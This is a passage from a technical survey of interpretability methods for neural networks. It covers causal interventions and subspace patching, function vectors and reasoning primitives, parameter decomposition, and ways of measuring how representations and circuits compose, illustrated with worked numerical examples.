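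Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, replied that this is not an illusion. They argued that inputs naturally cause variation along directions that don't affect later layers, and that a method that finds such directions has discovered a fact about the network's geometry. They also argued that the check would reject $h_3$. The part of $h_3$'s direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

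This second argument is weaker than it looks. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but the rescaled vector moves the output all the way to 5. The misleading direction then passes as well, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and every candidate reduces to it. So the toy network shows how the problem arises but is too small to test the remedy. Makelov and colleagues also concede that rotating its hidden layer would swap the misleading direction and $h_3$. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

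The dispute about the GPT-2 result is partly about what counts as success. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything, and report about 85% in their own study of the language model Alpaca. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers, as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably removes half of the difference matters even if it never changes the answer alone. Both scores take little compute, and it makes sense to report them together.

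The reply is plainly right on one point. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction can fit the trivial algorithm "give the source's answer". Because DAS has parameters to train, it needs many examples and a separate test set, like any trained model.

Held-out examples don't fully resolve the disagreement, since a dormant pathway could work just as reliably on new sentences. Méloux and colleagues treat the debate as being about what an explanation is for. A direction that changes the answer on demand is good enough for controlling a model, but to support the claim that the model normally uses it, the direction must also pass the check for disconnected parts.

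### Activations outside the normal range

The hidden state $(3, 2, 1)$ in the copying network never occurs on a real input, because the second unit is always 0. The patch along the MLP direction in GPT-2 also took the activations outside their usual range, making the layer's output separate the two name orders strongly, in the opposite direction from normal. The response of the later layers may then be weak evidence of how they usually work, as with circuits tested while the surrounding network is ablated.

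Interchange interventions partly avoid this problem because each patched value comes from a real input, so $S$ is never set to a value far outside its normal range. But the patched value and the other activations can still form a combination that never occurs on real inputs. Even the correct patch in the copying network produces $(1, 0, 5)$, although the first and third units are always equal on real inputs. The mismatch is harmless in that network because no later computation uses the first unit.

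Some mismatch is unavoidable, and defenders of these methods can reasonably say that creating it is the point of an experiment. If two quantities always vary together, the only way to find out which one matters is to separate them. The experimenter can still measure how much the patch disturbs the network. For the swap between $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(4, 5, 6)$, the patched run should correspond, under the algorithm, to a case with $S = 9$ and $z = 3$, and the real input $(4, 5, 3)$ has those values. If the activations after the patch resemble those for $(4, 5, 3)$, apart from traces of $x$ and $y$ that later layers ignore, the network is probably doing what it normally does.

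## Isolating reusable steps of a computation

Researchers need a candidate algorithm before they can test whether a network carries it out. One way to find candidates is to first identify algorithmic primitives, the minimal computational operations that a network reuses. For example, researchers who knew that a model can look up a distance, add two numbers and check a total could make much better guesses about how it plans a route.

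There are two main ways to make this definition measurable. One is to find a vector that, when added to the activations, makes the model perform the operation. The other is to split the network's weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for each input.

### Function vectors

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model has to work out from the examples that it should answer with an opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the place where the model represents the task it has worked out:

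1. For each attention head, average the output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Run the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Average this rise over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest values. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they kept ten.
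4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task $t$. If $A$ is the set of heads and $\bar a_j^t$ is the average output of head $j$, the function vector is

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in A} \bar a_j^t.$$

They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on prompts without any examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

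Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works only by making certain words more likely. They built a second vector that favoured the same top 100 words as the original. When the task was to give a word's opposite, the second vector reached an accuracy of only 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original. For naming capital cities it reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%, so on that task the favoured words explain much of the effect. Function vectors also lose their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than carry it out themselves.

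Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, treat function vectors as a way to study primitives empirically. But a primitive should be the same operation wherever it occurs, and function vectors only partly meet this condition. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, from open-ended prompts in two languages and from multiple-choice prompts. The open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the opposites vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" as the opposite of "salty" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in those prompts began with one.

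Todd and colleagues had found their vectors robust to 20 template changes, but those changes affected only prefixes and separators. Opiełka and colleagues also selected heads by a different rule, keeping those whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. The resulting vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in every format, though they usually steered the model less strongly than function vectors when the formats matched. Function vectors use almost none of these heads. A function vector therefore seems to carry something like "give the opposite, in this form of answer", which is less reusable than "give the opposite".

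### From single answers to long reasoning

Function vectors were developed for tasks with a one-word answer. *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models that write out pages of reasoning. It mainly studied Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with extra training in reasoning, on the travelling salesperson problem, where the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start.

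A simple rule for this problem is to go to the nearest unvisited city each time. In one of their six-city prompts, city 5 is the closest to city 0, at a distance of 37, so the route goes there first. Repeating the rule and then returning to city 0 gives the route 0–5–4–1–3–2–0, which has length $37+26+28+27+32+45=195$. The rule is quick but doesn't always find the shortest route. Choosing the nearest neighbour, adding up a route's distance and comparing two totals are all plausible primitives.

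The procedure for finding primitives has five steps:

1. Run written solutions through Phi-4 and record the activation at layer 17, of 40, for every token.
2. Sort the activations into 50 clusters with k-means, a standard method that places 50 centres and assigns each activation to the closest one.
3. Label each cluster by reading the tokens in it. GPT-4o also wrote labels, based on 50 tokens from each cluster with the 15 tokens on either side.
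4. Average the outputs of 35 attention heads over all the tokens in a cluster. This gives the cluster's primitive vector $v$. The heads are the ones with the largest effects on six simple word tasks from the earlier work on function vectors.
5. Add the vector to the residual stream while Phi-4 solves a problem, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, and measure whether the matching behaviour becomes more common. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.

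Each primitive has a behavioural hallmark that a program can count in the text. For `nearest_neighbor` it is the share of proposed routes that follow the nearest-neighbour rule, and for `generate_path` it is the number of different valid routes. The table shows how much each hallmark changes from the baseline without a vector. The third column gives the best result over six layers and a range of strengths. The fourth subtracts from this the best effect of adding the same vector just before the output, where it can only make particular tokens more or less likely. The last column gives the result when every vector is added at the same layer and strength.

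| Vector | Hallmark | Best setting | Best setting, minus effect just before the output | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `nearest_neighbor` | share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +33.2% | +0.7% |
| `generate_path` | number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +73.9% | +58.4% |
| `compute_distance` | tokens before the first distance sum | −86.5% | −44.8% | −85.9% |
| `final_answer` | tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −63.5% | −60.5% |
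| `compare_verify` | number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +30.5% |
| `compare_verify2` | number of verification words | +706.5% | +516.3% | −26.1% |

At the best settings, every hallmark responds most to a vector with a relevant label. This pattern would have been unlikely if the labels were wrong, so the experiment does test them. But picking the best of many settings inflates the effects, and favouring certain tokens could account for roughly 40% of the increase in nearest-neighbour routes and half of the increase in routes.

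Lippl and colleagues depart from the fixed setting only for `nearest_neighbor`, which they say works better in slightly earlier layers. The results at the fixed setting are mixed. Verification words became less common under all six vectors, including the two meant to increase them.

The best settings also disturb the rest of the reasoning. At the setting where `compute_distance` has its largest effect, the model stops proposing new valid routes. At the best setting for `compare_verify`, the number of routes falls by 95.5% while the number of comparison words increases twelvefold, so the model may be using comparison words without comparing much.

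### Word counts and late labels

Counting words is a weak way to detect an operation, because a model can write "wait, let me check" without checking anything. Lippl and colleagues repeated the earlier test, in which a substitute vector makes only the original vector's top 100 tokens more likely. The substitute had a smaller effect than the original on five of the six hallmarks, but it increased comparison words by 2,458.5%, more than twice the original's increase. For that hallmark, word counts therefore can't distinguish a model that compares routes from one that often writes "better" and "shorter".

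Hallmarks based on the structure of the answer are more convincing because a program can check whether a route follows the nearest-neighbour rule, regardless of the model's own description. For `final_answer`, the researchers also checked that the model produced a correctly formatted answer with a valid route. With the vector, such answers appeared 62.1% earlier, so the vector did more than trigger the tag that marks an answer.

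Researchers also assign the labels after clustering, so the labels are interpretations until someone tests them. K-means returns 50 clusters whether or not the model has 50 operations. Of the 46 clusters common enough to label, eight reflected punctuation, names and similar patterns of language. The automated labels can be too vague to tell operations apart. GPT-4o described the tokens of `compare_verify` as "Proposed alternative routes" and those of `generate_path` as "Proposed routes for alternative solutions".

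Most tokens in the `compare_verify` cluster were the total distance of a route, but the researchers noticed that a check or comparison often followed, and the human label describes that next step. They predicted that injecting the cluster's vector would make the model verify its work, and at the best settings it did increase both checking and comparison words. A stricter test would choose the label, hallmark, layer and strength on one set of problems and test them on another. It would also compare the vector with vectors made from random groups of tokens.

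### Transfer and addition

If a primitive is reusable, a vector taken from one task should work in another. Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors for "name the first node" and "name the last node" from short exercises on graphs, then injected them into Phi-4 while it was solving a travelling salesperson problem, just after it had written a route. The first-node vector made the model mention the first city more often ($p < 10^{-6}$), while the last-node vector did not ($p = 0.74$). Only the last-node vector made it mention the last city more often. This is good evidence of reuse because each vector had an effect that the other lacked.

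Their other transfer experiment is harder to interpret. Four vectors from AIME, a mathematics competition, all increased the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes. One was the vector for solving equations, whose label gives no reason to expect either effect. Perhaps all four vectors generally make the model explore more before answering.

Primitives should also combine. Todd and colleagues had tried this with lists of words, using the sum

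$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{copy first}}.$$

Given a list of countries, the new vector should make GPT-J produce the capital of the last one. GPT-J did so 60% of the time with the vector, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples instead. A vector built the same way to translate the last word into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples.

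Lippl and colleagues added two vectors, one for finding the last node of a path and one for choosing the node with the higher reward. The combined task presents two paths and asks for the end node with the higher reward. In one prompt, the paths end in A, with a reward of 65, and V, with a reward of 15. Another letter, Y, has a reward of 75 but is on neither path, so the answer is A. Llama-3-8B can solve such problems after seeing examples but not without them. Given the sum of the two vectors instead of examples, it did almost as well. The sum also worked in some of the Phi-4 and Qwen models they tried but failed in others, and there is no general rule yet for predicting which models it will work in.

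### Fingerprints

The clusters can also be used to compare whole solutions. The fingerprint of a solution is the share of its tokens in each cluster. For two fingerprints $f$ and $g$, the distance is

$$\chi(f,g) = \sum_i \frac{(f_i - g_i)^2}{f_i + g_i}.$$

Suppose there are three clusters, for proposing routes, adding distances and checking. One solution has shares of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and another has $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$. The distance is

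$$\frac{0.3^2}{0.7} + 0 + \frac{0.3^2}{0.7} \approx 0.26.$$

Identical fingerprints have a distance of 0, and solutions with no clusters in common have a distance of 2. The fingerprint contains only shares, not order, so a solution that checks each route as it goes can have the same fingerprint as one that checks them all at the end.

On six-city problems, Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions had similar fingerprints, while Phi-4's fell into two groups: those that tried routes by brute force and those that made a random guess without improving it. The nearest-neighbour cluster was more common in Phi-4-Reasoning's solutions, as were the clusters for verification, recalling instructions and planning the final answer.

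With 13 cities, however, two clusters labelled as nearest-neighbour heuristics were more common in Phi-4's solutions, but a direct check of the routes found that Phi-4-Reasoning started with a nearest-neighbour route much more often. Those clusters may reflect discussion of the heuristic more than its use. The fingerprints also come from running both models' text through Phi-4, so they show how Phi-4 represents the two sets of solutions and don't directly compare the computations inside the two models.

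### How small is a primitive?

Any operation can be divided further. Choosing the nearest neighbour, for example, involves looking up distances, comparing them and remembering which cities are left. Lippl and colleagues propose a causal criterion for how finely to divide operations: a primitive should be something an experimenter can induce. They can induce a preference for nearest neighbours, but doubt that anyone could induce a computation that selects only the nearest neighbour of the second city.

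This criterion rules out some units that are too fine, but it doesn't rule out units that are too coarse. For example, researchers can also induce politeness with a vector, though politeness is not a minimal operation. The criterion also depends on the tools, since an injection may fail either because the operation is not a unit in the model or because the 35 chosen heads do not carry it. The criterion is more useful when combined with a search for smaller parts. If experimenters can induce distance lookup and comparison separately, and the two together produce the nearest-neighbour rule, then the rule is a composite.

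### Splitting the weights

Even a perfect primitive vector would leave open how the network performs the operation, because the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition looks for the parts there. It treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta$ and writes it as a sum of components,

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c.$$

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three criteria for the components:

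- Faithfulness: they add up to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, since networks with different weights can behave identically.
- Minimality: as few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Simplicity: each uses as little machinery as possible, meaning few layers and matrices of low rank.

The small network with $W = (1, -1)$ that stores two features in one dimension illustrates the criteria. One faithful decomposition is $(1, 0) + (0, -1)$. If only the first feature is active, removing the second component doesn't change the output, so that input needs only one component. Another faithful decomposition is $(0.5, -0.5) + (0.5, -0.5)$, but every input with an active feature then needs both components. Minimality therefore favours the first decomposition, which has one component per feature.

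Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a network's parameters matters for an input. It keeps the top few components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. On a network that stores five features in two dimensions, APD found the directions of the weight matrix's five columns almost exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but made the columns about 11% too short. Standard matrix factorisations can find at most two components in that matrix. APD also separated 100 functions that a network computed with 50 neurons, although some components contained traces of a second function.

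APD is impractical for larger networks because every component is as large as the network. It is also sensitive to the number of components the researcher chooses to keep, and its gradient-based estimates of which components matter can be wrong. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size components with rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. Each piece, $u_c v_c^\top$, reads the activation along the direction $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$.

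A small network learns to predict each piece's causal importance $g_c$ on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies every piece by a random number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1,

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top,$$

and requires the output to stay the same. A penalty keeps the importances low. An important piece with $g_c = 1$ stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ has to be removable by any amount. This method recovered the known parts of all the toy networks in the study, including some that defeated APD. Operations that span several layers still require a further step that groups the pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method, L3D, that reconstructs gradients instead of the weights themselves.

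### Decomposing a language model

The successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), is the first of these methods to cover a full language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD adds a fourth criterion, that removing any combination of unimportant pieces must leave the output unchanged.

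If we add two more components, $(5, 0)$ and $(-5, 0)$, to the toy decomposition, they cancel. Removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one ruins it whenever the first feature is active. A test that always removes all the unimportant components together would miss this. It would also accept a decomposition with one made-up component for every training example, which is just a lookup table. During training, VPD searches for the most damaging combinations of components to remove, instead of relying only on random ones.

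VPD also has a better measure of simplicity. The undivided matrix $(1, -1)$ already has rank one, and an input with one active feature needs only that single piece, so neither rank nor minimality favors splitting it into one piece per feature. VPD adds a penalty proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$ for each piece that matters at $n$ positions in a batch. If each feature is active on its own at 7 positions, the penalty is proportional to $14 \log_2 15 \approx 54.7$ for the undivided matrix and $2 \times 7 \log_2 8 = 42$ for two separate pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this kind of merging in some decompositions, where one piece served two unrelated purposes depending on the sign of its input. They consider the penalty only a stand-in, because nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is.

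The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Making up to eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number used, whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is evidence that the decomposition avoids the splitting seen in SAEs.

Some pieces also span several of the usual units. One pair in the second layer makes the model attend to recent tokens and has weights in all six attention heads. Removing the query half of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect. A circuit with heads as nodes would split this operation across several nodes.

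The evidence that the pieces are sufficient is weaker. Prediction loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the important pieces remained, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The fourth criterion also holds only against a limited search. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of removals, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, since a strong enough search can exploit noise in parts the model barely uses, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

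The choice of test affects which pieces are included in a circuit. For the prompt "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. A circuit of 14 pieces predicts the bracket correctly when all the other pieces are removed, but fails completely when a search chooses which of them to restore. A larger circuit, selected under this harsher test, includes pieces from the second layer's attention. Removing those pieces from the original model lowers the probability to 0.015. Removing them when everything outside the larger circuit is also removed leaves the probability near 1, so the simpler test would make an essential step look unnecessary.

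If a piece performs a specific job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the start of text emoticons such as ":)" and changed its writing direction so that the model would complete them as ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects. They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the weights. LoRA did better than the manual edit on both nearby text and text in general when trained on 947 examples, but did worse on text in general when trained on only 10. The researchers picked this case because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so although it shows that such an edit is possible, most operations may be harder to isolate.

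## Measuring how parts combine

Explaining a network requires knowing both what its parts are and how they combine. Researchers use the word "composition" for at least three kinds of combination. Parts of a representation compose if the network builds its activation for "red square" from a representation of red and a representation of square. Components compose if one uses another's output, as when an attention head uses the output of an earlier head. Subnetworks compose if the network reuses the subnetwork for a small task within a larger task. Each kind needs its own measurement, and a result about one provides little evidence about the others.

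### Red plus square

Suppose that a layer of a vision network has two neurons, with these activations for four images:

| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| blue | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| red | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

Changing the colour from blue to red adds (3, 0) to the activation for a square, and it adds (3, 0) for a circle too. The four points form a parallelogram. The parallelogram test compares the two colour changes:

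$$\text{gap} = \left\|(a_{\text{red circle}} - a_{\text{blue circle}}) - (a_{\text{red square}} - a_{\text{blue square}})\right\|.$$

Here the gap is 0. If the activation for the red circle were (4, 5) instead, the colour change would be (3, 2) for circles and (3, 0) for squares. The gap would be 2, and no single vector would represent the change from blue to red for both shapes.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure that covers any number of properties, as well as nested structures. The experimenter has to know the structure of each input, and chooses a composition function $*$, such as addition, and a distance $\delta$. A search then finds one vector $\eta$ for each primitive property, so that the composed vectors come as close as possible to the network's activations. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction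 error (TRE). For coloured shapes,

$$\text{TRE} = \min_{\eta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\!\left(a_i,\; \eta_{\text{colour}(i)} * \eta_{\text{shape}(i)}\right).$$

In the original table the error is 0. With the red circle at (4, 5), one of the best choices is (1, 0) for blue, (4, 1) for red, (0, 0.5) for square and (0, 3.5) for circle. Each of the four sums misses its target by 0.5, so the TRE is 0.5. With addition, ordinary distance and only four combinations, the TRE is always a quarter of the parallelogram gap.

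An error of 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself, because doubling every activation would double the error. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the TRE by the error that the same activations give with randomly assigned properties. If we swap the labels "red square" and "red circle" in the altered example, the error rises to 1.5, so the ratio is about 0.33.

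The choice of composition function matters more. If any function is allowed, every network can get a perfect score from a function that looks up the stored activation for each combination. Unrestricted alignment maps make causal abstraction trivial in much the same way. Andreas concludes that the experimenter has to commit to a restricted composition function in advance. The function can still have some free parameters. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the measure to phrases in language models and fits a function that predicts the representation of a whole phrase from those of its two parts.

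There is some evidence that TRE tracks what people mean by composition. Andreas computed it for two-word phrases, using addition to combine the word representations, and compared the results with human ratings of how far each phrase's meaning follows from its words. Phrases with higher ratings tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the highest.

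A low TRE can also be trivial. A network that gives the same activation for every input has a TRE of 0, because one constant vector is easy to write as a sum. This happened in an experiment with 100 pairs of networks, in which a speaker saw two objects and sent a string of symbols, and a listener had to work out the objects' properties. Training left out a third of the possible object pairs. Speakers whose messages had a lower TRE lost less reward on the unseen object pairs ($r = 0.50$). But they also earned less reward overall ($r = 0.57$), largely because many of them sent the same message whatever they saw. A speaker that does this earns little reward even on the object pairs used in training, so its reward can't fall much on new ones.

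### Expressive but simple

A better measure would give a low score to a representation that hardly distinguishes its inputs. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, build this into a definition based on compression. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Their shortest program for a set of activations $Z$ first lists a short "sentence" of symbols for each activation, such as "red, square", and then applies a function $f$ that turns sentences into activations. With $W$ for the sentences, the score is

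$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)} = \frac{K(W) + K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}{K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f)}.$$

The last term counts the bits needed to correct whatever $f$ gets wrong. A high score requires varied activations and a simple, accurate $f$.

Suppose that we have 1,000 activations for ten colours and ten shapes. Saying which of the 100 combinations occurred takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits each, or about 6,644 bits in total. If every vector that $f$ stores costs 64 bits, $f$ makes no errors, and we ignore the few bits for the program itself, three possible networks score as follows:

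| Representation | Cost of $f$ | $C(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|
| a colour vector plus a shape vector | 20 vectors, 1,280 bits | 7,924 / 1,280 ≈ 6.2 |
| an unrelated vector for every combination | 100 vectors, 6,400 bits | 13,044 / 6,400 ≈ 2.0 |
| the same vector for every input | 1 vector, 64 bits | 64 / 64 = 1 |

TRE with addition would give a perfect score to both the first network and the last. The compression score distinguishes them without requiring anyone to choose addition beforehand, but its value depends on the sample. With 10,000 activations, the first network would score about 53, so only scores from samples of the same size are comparable.

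The serious drawback is that nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and even an approximate search for the best sentences is hard. In their experiments with trained networks, Elmoznino and colleagues used cases where the sentences were already known. They trained agents to describe objects to each other, then trained another model to predict the object from the message and added up its errors as it learned. The ordinary agents' language scored 1, the minimum, which means the messages had an arbitrary relation to the objects. Agents that were periodically reset and relearned the language from the previous generation scored higher. The researchers outline a way to estimate the score for a hidden layer whose parts are unknown, which is the usual situation in interpretability, but leave it to future work.

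### Right angles

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study what a representation must look like for a network to recognise combinations of concepts it has never seen. They state three formal requirements for such generalisation and prove that, under standard training, any representation that meets them must be a sum of one component per concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. They found that the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of vision models partly have this structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

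Activations can pass the parallelogram test even if the directions for two attributes aren't perpendicular. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) for a blue square, (4, 1) for a red square, (4, 3) for a blue circle and (7, 3) for a red circle. The colour change is (3, 0) for both shapes, so the gap is 0, but the shape change is (3, 2), which isn't perpendicular to the colour change. Measuring redness along the colour direction therefore gives 4 for both the red square and the blue circle.

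A linear probe could still separate the colours perfectly, because the first activation minus 1.5 times the second is −0.5 for both blue images and 2.5 for both red ones. So reading the colour doesn't require right angles, and the right angles in the theorem must come from its stronger requirements and from the way training works. The theorem gives a necessary condition, so finding the structure in a model does not prove that the model will generalise.

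### One head reading another

A head can read every earlier head's output from the residual stream, but it may use little of it. The head computes how much to attend to each position by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position it can attend to. It then copies a third vector, the value, from those positions. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one in three ways, known as query, key and value composition.

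Induction heads, like those in the John and Mary circuit, depend on key composition because their keys contain what an earlier head recorded about the previous token.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed scores for all three in a 2021 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread. If $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ is the matrix with which a later head compares queries and keys, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ describes what an earlier head writes, the score for key composition is

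$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\|_F\; \|W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}$, and value composition replaces it with the later head's $W_{OV}$. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier head writes.

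It's harder to say what a high score is. Nick Turner and Jack Strand proposed a smaller denominator, which *formalizing composition* explains. It pairs the strengths of the two matrices' main directions, from strongest to weakest, to give the largest product that matrices with those strengths could have. Two idealised heads the size of GPT-2 small's illustrate the difference. Each acts equally strongly on 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

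| Directions that both heads use | Original score | Score with the smaller denominator |
|---|---|---|
| all 64 | 0.125 | 1 |
| a random overlap | about 0.036 | about 0.29 |
| exactly one | 0.016 | 0.125 |

The original score for perfectly matched heads is only 0.125. The new denominator fixes this, but random heads still score 0.29. To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. In their small two-layer model, most pairs of heads then scored below zero.

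However, the random baseline only shows whether two heads overlap more than unrelated matrices would, so a negative result doesn't rule out communication between them. In the table, a pair that shares exactly one direction scores less than half as much as a random pair, but that one direction could carry the fact that a name has already occurred. Trained heads may use mostly separate directions and share a few that matter.

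The same article reports that a bug made the team's software compute the wrong quantity for the published diagram. The corrected diagram still showed that the induction heads relied on the previous-token head, but it revealed more composition, including two induction heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens.

These scores use only the weights, so they measure how well one head could pass information to another, not how much it passes on actual inputs. An ablation can test whether that information matters to the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues removed the contribution of every path that runs through the values of two successive heads, while keeping the attention patterns fixed, and found that the model's predictions hardly got worse. Value composition was therefore unimportant in that model, though it may matter more in larger ones.

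A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread starts from activations instead. It writes the query side and the key side as sums of features and multiplies them out, so that the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

If a feature for "this is a name" has strength 2 at the current position, a feature for "a name came before" has strength 3 at an earlier one, and the product of their directions through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, that pair adds 3 to the attention score. Calculating these contributions shows which features made a head attend to a position on a particular prompt, which can't be determined from the weights alone. But the explanation depends on having the right features, which is uncertain.

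Measures of composition can also depend on the text used to make them. *When Do Transformer Components Compose?* (Ren, Lee and Kondor) tests a criterion for grouping a model's components by their contributions to the predicted probabilities. The measurements were stable on held-out data, but whether they carried over to a different collection of text depended on the model and on how finely it was divided.

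### Looking for subtasks inside a task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, ask whether a network that learns a compound task solves its subtasks separately. In one of their tasks, the network sees four images of two shapes. In three of them, one shape is inside the other and touching it, and the network has to pick the fourth. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could compare each image with a stored template for the whole pattern. They test for separate parts in four steps:

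1. Train the network on the full task and freeze its weights.
2. Search for a small set of weights that can tell "inside" from "not inside" when all the other weights are zero.
3. Test this subnetwork on cases where the odd image differs only in "inside", and on cases where it differs only in "touching".
4. Restore the other weights, remove the subnetwork, and repeat both tests.

Suppose the subnetwork gets 95% of the "inside" cases right and 30% of the "touching" cases, where guessing would give 25%. Suppose also that the rest of the network gets 40% of the "inside" cases right and 90% of the "touching" cases. These results would suggest that the network has separate parts for the two kinds of case. A network that relied on one template should do about equally well on both, with or without the subnetwork.

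Lepori and colleagues ran the test on two kinds of image network and on a small version of BERT, whose tasks involved grammatical agreement, for a total of 16 combinations of network, task and subtask. The subnetwork's accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds of case in all 16, but the accuracy of the network that remained after its removal differed significantly in only 8. One image network seemed to check for contact in a small, separate part but to count shapes more diffusely. Starting from pretrained weights made the parts more consistently separate in BERT but had no clear benefit for the image networks.

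For every subtask, the researchers tried many search settings and kept the one that best separated the two subtasks on validation examples. This selection alone would be expected to produce some of the separation in the positive results. Searches in networks with random weights control for this effect. Three of the six results for the main image network did not differ significantly from these controls, while the results for BERT did. The evidence for separate subtasks is therefore stronger for grammar than for images.

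The test also requires someone to name the subtasks first. A network that divides the problem into different subtasks would fail it, even if its parts were perfectly separate.

### Joining circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, went on to ask what happens when one puts two subnetworks together. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings, and then searched for a separate circuit of neurons for each. Six of the operations work on a single string:

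| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

Each of these six circuits closely reproduced the model's output probabilities on its own task, scoring above 0.94 out of 1. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy, but the copy circuit could not do their tasks. This is roughly what one would expect if the network uses copying as a step in those tasks, and most of the copy circuit's neurons do lie inside the other circuits.

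Averaging the score over all tokens can make two circuits look more alike than they are. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so copying is correct there. At the positions where the two operations give different tokens, the circuit kept copying and scored 0.01.

Counting shared neurons is no more reliable. Overlap, the number of neurons in both circuits divided by the number in either, was 0.20 to 0.30 for most pairs. The largest circuit kept 39% of the neurons, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.24. Smaller circuits would overlap less by chance, so each pair needs its own baseline. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had higher overlaps than most, at 0.36 to 0.42, but were comparatively poor at one another's tasks.

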